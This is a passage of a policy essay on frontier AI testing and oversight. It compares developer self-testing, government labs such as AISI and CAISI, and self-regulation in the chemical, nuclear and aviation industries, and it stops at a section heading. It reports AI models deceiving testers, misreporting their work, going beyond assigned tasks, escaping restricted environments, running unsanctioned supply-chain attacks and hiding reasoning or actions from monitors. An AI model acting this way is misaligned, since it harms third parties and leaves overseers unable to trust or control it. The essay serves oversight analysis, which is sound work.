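After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the part of its training that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused more broadly, stopping training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools. Condon quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to pause again.

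Condon reported that OpenAI announced the second pause hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. OpenAI later attributed the pause to the research model that had got onto the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It must therefore have begun around 20 September, several days before the public heard of it.

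Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI cut off internet access and fixed the flaws within days. One was in a compression program that much of the web relies on, so the exercise also helped other companies. This is a strong example of red-teaming by a developer with skilled attackers and full access to its own systems.

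But OpenAI alone decided that the repairs were good enough, and it announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to the Straits Times. OpenAI has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could make such checks routine.

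### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately report what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

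OpenAI's decision to give up a major product the day before its annual developer conference is the best evidence so far that a company's own tests can stop a release. Feffer and colleagues found no such decision in the six earlier exercises they studied. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have released the model with a few more filters, or quietly moved the date.

Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders therefore don't know how bad a model must be before OpenAI holds it back. Earlier that month, the company had released GPT-6 Astra, which still tried to get round barriers in some tests, but less often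 than GPT-5.6 Sol had. Perhaps OpenAI's working rule is that a new model must not be worse than the last one. That would prevent backsliding but allow any fault that the earlier model already had.

OpenAI also made the decision under unusual pressure. It had announced its second pause three days earlier, and lawmakers were urging AI companies to slow down. A release that ended in another accident could have hurt OpenAI's business more than the delay did. If so, delaying served both the company's commercial interest and public safety, and the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less pressure when the two conflict.

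Neither Rai nor The Free Press Journal gave a new release date for GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a model protects customers from it, but the company can still use it internally. In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Some of the models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. International Business Times UK relayed the report but added no independent evidence. Anthropic's spokesperson did not dismiss the concern, replying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as the summer's accidents had already shown.

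### The faults that testing caught

GPT-6.1 Astra attracted attention because OpenAI had already planned its launch. When testers find a fault at an ordinary time, engineers usually fix it and nobody outside the company hears of it. The public learned that GPT-4o sometimes imitated its users' voices from the model's system card, where OpenAI chose to describe the fault. Accidents that harm outsiders are much harder to keep quiet, so the public record contains most of the conspicuous failures but only a small, selected share of testing's successes.

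As a result, nobody outside the companies can calculate how well their testing works. If testing missed ten dangerous faults, the same ten accidents would appear in the news whether it had caught ten others or 10,000. It would be a poor safeguard in the first case and a good one in the second, though perhaps still not good enough for faults that could kill people.

Companies could publish the number of serious faults they find before release, who found them, and how many more were found afterwards. These figures would leave out faults that nobody has found yet, but two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of those. Suppose a company's own testers find 40 serious faults, outside testers find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The outside testers found half of the company's 40, so they probably found about half of all the serious faults, which puts the total at about 60. Together the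 teams have found 50, so about ten remain undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that the two teams search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. But both teams tend to find the obvious faults first, so their lists overlap more and the estimate of hidden faults comes out too low. Ten would therefore be closer to a minimum. A company that relies only on its own testers can't make even this rough calculation, because it has only one list.

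## Self-regulation and delegated certification in other industries

Outsiders can't yet measure how well AI companies' own testing works, but researchers have measured the effects of self-regulation in older industries. Since 1987, US factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions to the federal government. Researchers could therefore compare companies that had promised to do better with those that hadn't.

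### Chemicals: codes without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required continuing reductions but didn't specify their size. Each company set its own targets, judged its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive.

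The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for at least the first several years. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks resemble this arrangement because each developer writes its own rules and judges whether it has followed them.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The self-regulation program had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that figure.

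Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. A stricter method, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, found no statistically significant effect, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, though they were more confident that it did no good. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme had not caused.

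Companies that join a programme may differ from those that don't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for pressures that push a company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gave the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join but wouldn't directly clean up its plant in Louisiana.

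Using 1988–2001 data on 3,278 plants, the study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The method assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner techniques from one plant to another, which is debatable. Still, neither this study nor the earlier one found that members cleaned up faster.

The same problem affects comparisons between AI companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum kept more of the White House commitments than other companies did, but that may be because the more careful companies were the ones that joined.

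Responsible Care seems to have worked better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, so both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. A likely reason for the difference between accidents and routine emissions is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and gets into the newspapers, while routine emissions do the company little harm. If AI companies behave similarly, they will be good at preventing faults that their customers can see, such as GPT-4o's flattery, and less reliable at preventing harm to people who aren't their customers.

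The programme also benefited the companies themselves. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others after the industry set up the programme. Fewer accidents would benefit everyone, but a trade association can also protect its members by improving the industry's reputation, whether or not the industry becomes safer.

From 2005, the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, required its members to get certified by independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect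 on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing safety goals, not whether its emissions were below a set level. An AI auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework could have just as little effect.

The comparison is partly unfair to AI companies, because some of their frameworks set thresholds that trigger specific safeguards, and Responsible Care had no such thresholds for pollution. But it also makes them look better than they should, because they don't publish the same figures every year for every model, as chemical plants do for their emissions. Researchers therefore couldn't repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies.

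### Gujarat: changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Until an experiment in 2009, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit.

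Those safeguards had little effect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements. Many of the readings they reported were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention.

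The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
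4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest firms.

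The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much the readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations and could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks alone would be weak if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

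The experiment provides the strongest evidence of the four cases because the researchers assigned plants at random and measured pollution themselves. It suggests that being a separate organisation does not by itself make a tester independent. A tester that an AI company selects, pays and can choose not to rehire has some of the same reasons to be lenient as the Gujarati auditors, even if it never falsifies anything.

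But repeating an AI test is harder than repeating a pollution reading. Two competent teams sampling the same chimney should get similar results, while METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A regulator that paid testers for agreeing with a second team might reward them for using the same questionable scoring rule. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of plants, but only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and many of the experts have worked for the developers or hope to.

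### Nuclear power: self-regulation with a regulator behind it

Supporters of self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended an industry safety body. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the industry formed INPO in response. The plants fund INPO, which sends experienced plant operators to inspect each one. It also covers how utilities organise and manage their plants, an area where the National Academies noted that federal rules were limited.

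Nuclear plant operators have a financial reason to care about one another's safety, because after a major accident all of them must contribute to the damages that private insurance doesn't cover. The newsletter writer Reddy thinks this is partly why the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) emerged. Devanney, who also writes a newsletter, adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership close to compulsory even though it is formally voluntary. Neither writer is a neutral historian of the industry.

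Peer pressure works better when the peers can call in someone with legal power, and INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, drawing on his work, report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

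Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but this is harder to prove than the Gujarat result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that nearly all companies in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at the same time, leaving no non-members to compare them with. Three Mile Island had also frightened the operators and the government, so plants might have become safer without INPO.

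Critics doubted that the regulator posed much of a threat to the industry. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes a senior NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had given in to industry pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The group was campaigning for tougher regulation and chose quotations that supported its case. Even so, a regulator that relies on an industry body for years may lose the will or the expertise to overrule it.

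In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. The most successful example of self-regulation in this section therefore gives little support for going without a regulator.

The comparison with AI is weakest on competition. Government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so they could share safety lessons without losing many customers. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks, and some of its safety methods are trade secrets. A bad accident can also destroy the operator's own reactor, whereas an AI developer may lose nothing when someone uses its model to harm a third party.

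Even in nuclear power, self-regulation may have trouble attracting newcomers. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Companies that did not live through the accident that led to a safety body's creation may see less reason to join it.

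### The Boeing 737 MAX: a certified aircraft that crashed twice

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes the two crashes that followed. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds.

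Good Morning America explains that Congress had mandated a programme, Organization Designation Authorization, under which the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees checked parts of the design on the government's behalf. This gave the FAA access to people who understood the aircraft, but their careers depended on a company that wanted to sell it.

*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The staff were particularly troubled that the aircraft had complied with the rules. If Boeing had broken them, better enforcement might have been enough.

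Congress changed the law in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and their managers may not interfere with it. Manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems. The FAA can't delegate its findings on the most critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. Congress kept delegation, presumably because the agency could not replace all of the industry's engineers.

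The 737 MAX is evidence against relying on either company testing or government certification. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and still made a fatally wrong assumption, and the FAA certified the aircraft. An AI agency without technical staff would also be tempted to let developers do the testing and then certify the results. The public might trust that certificate more than a developer's own system card, even though both would rest on much the same evidence.

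Certification also did little to speed up the correction. The 737 MAX was still carrying passengers more than four months after its first crash. An authority that approves AI models would need a rule for when an incident is serious enough to suspend approval. There was no such rule in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

Altman compared AI with aeroplanes in 2025, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes Anthropic's 2026 proposal as an FAA-style testing regime. The comparison has limits because a plane crash is public and investigators can usually establish its cause, whereas a fraud or cyberattack may never be traced to a particular model. An aviation agency can also ground every aircraft of one type, but no agency can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

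### The conditions, applied to AI

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, concludes that effective programmes have some outside power to discipline their members, clear and impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. The cases suggest a slightly longer list of features. The table omits aircraft certification because it was a legal requirement from the start.

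| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Gujarat's reformed audits | US nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that outsiders can measure | Yes, through compulsory emissions reports | Yes, through repeat readings | Partly, through plant inspections |
| Small failures that recur | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Not important | Strong, with shared accident costs |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors; penalties for plants | Peer pressure and trouble getting insurance |
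| A regulator in reserve | Present, but didn't enforce the codes | Yes | Yes, with power to close plants |

Responsible Care had three of the five and still didn't reduce pollution faster, so the last two probably matter most. Four cases are too few to be sure, and the industries differ in many other ways.

AI largely lacks **measurable outcomes**. Each company scores its models on its own scale, and the scores measure harm only indirectly. Some harms could be counted the same way at every company, such as the number of organisations a developer's agents have broken into. But OpenAI had to search its own records to find such break-ins, and a company that didn't search would have a lower count.

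Small failures are common in AI models. Users discover jailbreaks, agents try to get round barriers, and developers can often correct these faults within days. Company testing and staged release should work best on these small failures, but a model's minor faults don't necessarily indicate what its worst ones will be. AI companies also replace their leading models within months, while nuclear operators run the same reactors for decades, so some lessons from one AI model don't apply to the next.

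AI companies partly share a reputation. The attack on Hugging Face led politicians to demand rules for the whole industry, not only for OpenAI. But developers also compete for customers by claiming to be safer than their rivals, and one company's accident may send business to another. The chemical industry is another reason for caution, since its companies had a strong shared reason to look better and still didn't cut pollution faster.

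The AI industry has almost no internal **sanctions**. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, according to Lawfare, but the forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. It would also find it hard to punish anyone because US antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that companies can impose on one another, as King and Lenox note. A law could copy the nuclear industry's shared liability by requiring all developers to help pay for a very large accident. This would give them a reason to monitor one another, although careful developers would object to insuring reckless ones.

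The **regulator in reserve** only partly exists. As of early December 2026, CAISI can't stop a release, though the export controls on Fable 5 showed that the government can force a model offline by other means. Such a power frightens companies but gives them little guidance if they don't know what would trigger it. California can fine a developer for violating the developer's own framework, which resembles enforcing the Responsible Care codes without setting a limit on pollution.

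Several people have proposed filling the last two gaps with a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokers fund. The Cato Institute explains that FINRA and its predecessors wrote rules, inspected firms and could expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised these bodies and reviewed their rules. Thomas (2026) proposed this model for AI in April and reports that Google adopted it in June. In July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called for a similar, federally supervised body and said he wanted it running before the end of the year.

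A body of this kind could be much stronger than the Frontier Model Forum, because a developer couldn't escape its rules by leaving. It would still depend on a government regulator willing to overrule it, and the 737 MAX shows how an agency can come to rely too heavily on the companies it oversees. Its inspectors would also need something to measure beyond whether each developer had a safety framework and followed it. Otherwise, the body might have no more effect than the Responsible Care auditors had.

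## What government testers and independent auditors add

Two government laboratories, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, already examine advanced AI models before public release, but neither can stop a release. Private evaluators such as METR do similar work at a developer's invitation, and several laws and proposals would give outside auditors a more formal role. Both government and private evaluators have found faults that company testers missed, but the developer still largely decides what these evaluators may see and what happens to their findings.

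### How a government laboratory tests a model

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that AISI, which dates from 2023, routinely tests advanced models before release with the developers' consent. The developer gives the testers access to the model, often with some of its safeguards switched off, because a filter that blocks hacking requests also hides what the model could do for someone who got past it. The testers can attack the safeguards in a separate test, as AISI and the US government did with Claude Fable 5.

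Government testers can also draw on knowledge that a company lacks. When AISI built a simulated company network in 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber security, helped review the network's security design. US officials keep their main test of AI models' hacking ability classified.

Keeping test questions secret also prevents models from seeing them during training. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the browser flaws in a public test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which makes data and tests for AI models, gave the same reason for withholding the questions in DualChem, a chemistry test his company built with CAISI. The answers to its 600 questions could help either a legitimate chemist or someone with harmful plans. Scale tried the test on about 30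 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%.

The researchers were more surprised by the models' judgement, because the models usually answered questions even when they recognised that the questions might be dangerous. Tests that use openly harmful requests would probably not have shown this. Scale isn't entirely independent, since Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.

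When the testing ends, the laboratory reports to the developer, which can fix the faults, delay the model or release it as it is.

### Faults that company testers had missed

An early case involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product released in July 2025 that uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to attackers. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which the agent follows new instructions contained in text it reads while working. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

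OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But CAISI had used its early access mainly to learn how the system worked and found the flaws in the released product, so this was not a success for pre-release testing.

Anthropic gave a similar account the same month, after letting both laboratories attack the classifiers that guard its Claude models. The laboratories found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different forbidden requests, which disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned that part of its defences instead of blocking only that jailbreak. The laboratories had tested prototypes as well as released systems, so the company had a chance to fix some weaknesses before release.

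Both developers chose to tell these stories, which reflect well on everyone involved. The stories don't show how often a laboratory finds a serious fault or how often a developer declines to fix one.

### Opposite results on GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. It wanted to know whether a model asked only to complete a hacking exercise would attack targets outside it, as OpenAI's agents had with Hugging Face. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so nothing it did could reach a real system. AISI had good reason for this precaution, because it had published its own incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. It ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off to see what the model would attempt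 if nothing intervened.

In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. The preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Sol had done worse than Astra on OpenAI's own test for the same kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI built after the attack on Hugging Face.

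| Model | OpenAI's test: substantial attack on a planted target | AISI's test: full attack on an out-of-scope target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No figure | 0%, on fewer tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

A reader would conclude from OpenAI's figures alone that the company had solved the problem, and from AISI's alone that the problem had grown. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because OpenAI planted an easy target in the equipment around the exercise, while AISI's simulation offered targets across an imitation internet. OpenAI had warned that its zero was limited evidence about other situations, and AISI's result justified the warning. This is probably the best public example of what a second tester adds. AISI found the problem by testing a different situation, which didn't require better staff or more computers than OpenAI had.

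Part of the behaviour came from vague instructions. When AISI reran the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and told the model explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two earlier models never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It only got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, whereas a human supervisor might have refused. Astra sometimes took the reply as a yes, even after noting in its reasoning that it was probably automated.

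The 29.2% figure does not measure how often Astra attacks strangers in ordinary use, because customers get the model with its classifiers on and few of them ask it to complete a hacking exercise. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. But after reading the transcripts and comparing them with real incidents, AISI thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation too.

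OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its results on 28 September. No public account describes OpenAI changing the model before launch in response to the test. AISI pointed instead to OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block these attacks, and advised that sandboxing and monitoring might also be needed. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards without announcing it. The first customers could not read the less favorable of the two results until more than three weeks after the release began.

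AISI based its scenarios partly on incidents that had already happened. It concedes that a full assessment would also have to find failures that no earlier model had shown. It says how to do this is an open technical question, and the government laboratory is no further ahead on it than the companies are.

### A simulated network with no planted way in

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports the results of a harder exercise. Most simulated networks for testing hackers contain a weakness that their designers put there on purpose. The network in this exercise, called Zero Energy, has no intentional route in, and its designers tried to make it secure. The models had to take control of its research section.

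GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results look worse than those of Irregular, the private firm that saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Its test network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, and a standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Government testers make mistakes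 too, but AISI published this one, so readers can take it into account.

The NCSC used the findings to tell British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, added that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. A developer has less reason to warn the potential targets of AI attacks, because its customers are the people who use the model. For the wider public, these warnings may be as useful as finding faults for the developer to fix.

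### Access that depends on two governments

AISI can test American models only if American companies share them, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint, citing Politico. An unnamed official said the administration wanted to review new models and secure US systems before its partners got access. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

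Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI lacked access to the model. He said it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including Astra, and that its relationships with developers let it test models that represented jumps in ability across the industry. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

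The administration soon reversed itself. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that US developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration had an understandable reason for wanting to examine the models first. But a British law requiring approval before a model's sale in Britain would have been harder to set aside, because a developer that stayed away would have lost the British market, whereas Anthropic lost nothing obvious under the voluntary arrangement.

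Governments can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes results from a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. Governments can use such an assessment to warn defenders, but it comes too late to delay the release of a model that people have already downloaded.

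### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order that governs US testing on 2 June 2026, the day OpenAI published its plan for compulsory CAISI evaluations. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the text. It set several agencies 60 days to design a process with four parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
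2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the trial with trusted partners, so the government sees the model early in the staged release, when a serious finding could still change who gets access. But developers train and test models internally well before that, and the July attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test.

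The process covers only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The benchmark is also not designed to test whether a model follows instructions, which is what AISI tested in Astra.

The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. It also didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later to force Claude Fable 5 offline. Developers may decline the review but must comply with export controls, and the review's rules don't specify when the government will use those controls.

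In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the analysis, argues that no qualified outsider is in a position to catch errors. She also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get valuable early access to powerful models.

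The criticism of the NSA's double role is fair, with two qualifications. Other agencies help build the benchmark, so the NSA does not write the standard entirely alone. The standard also determines only which models the government asks to examine. If the NSA sets it too high, a dangerous model may escape review, but no developer is barred from selling its model. The arrangement would be much more troubling if the director could also block a release.

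Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, act as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their funding rules keep them from depending on the developers. But they depend on government sponsors, and the Pentagon, which would appoint them under her plan, also oversees the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the officials whose work they were checking.

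### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

OpenAI had put Astra through the review by then. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." His willingness suggests the review was not very burdensome, or that OpenAI thought refusing would be worse. It doesn't show whether officials found any faults, whether OpenAI corrected them, or whether anyone in government advised against the launch.

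The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and in September received 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, judged the records only very partly revealing in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). He describes the framework as a secret system for evaluating which models may be released. This overstates its legal force, since the order gives no official a veto, but his mistake, if it is one, is hard to avoid when the document is secret. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

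Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. But the government could publish facts about the procedure, such as how many models it has examined, how long each review took and whether the developer made changes. None of this would reveal how to break into anything, and AISI's report on Astra included far more.

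### CAISI's budget and independence

CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The public has little basis for a newer count because the office suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August Congress was asking why. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Its director was out within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in.

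Two former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The reporting line matters less than the fact that CAISI has stopped publishing, because outsiders now have no way to notice if its conclusions change for political reasons.

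The June order made CAISI's job harder by giving the central decision to the NSA and consulting the Commerce Department only through CAISI's parent institute. With its present budget, CAISI could not credibly take over companies' testing. Even to check a sample of their tests, it would have to choose carefully, because the companies release new models every few months and a single run of a hard exercise can last many hours.

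### Who chooses and pays the private auditor

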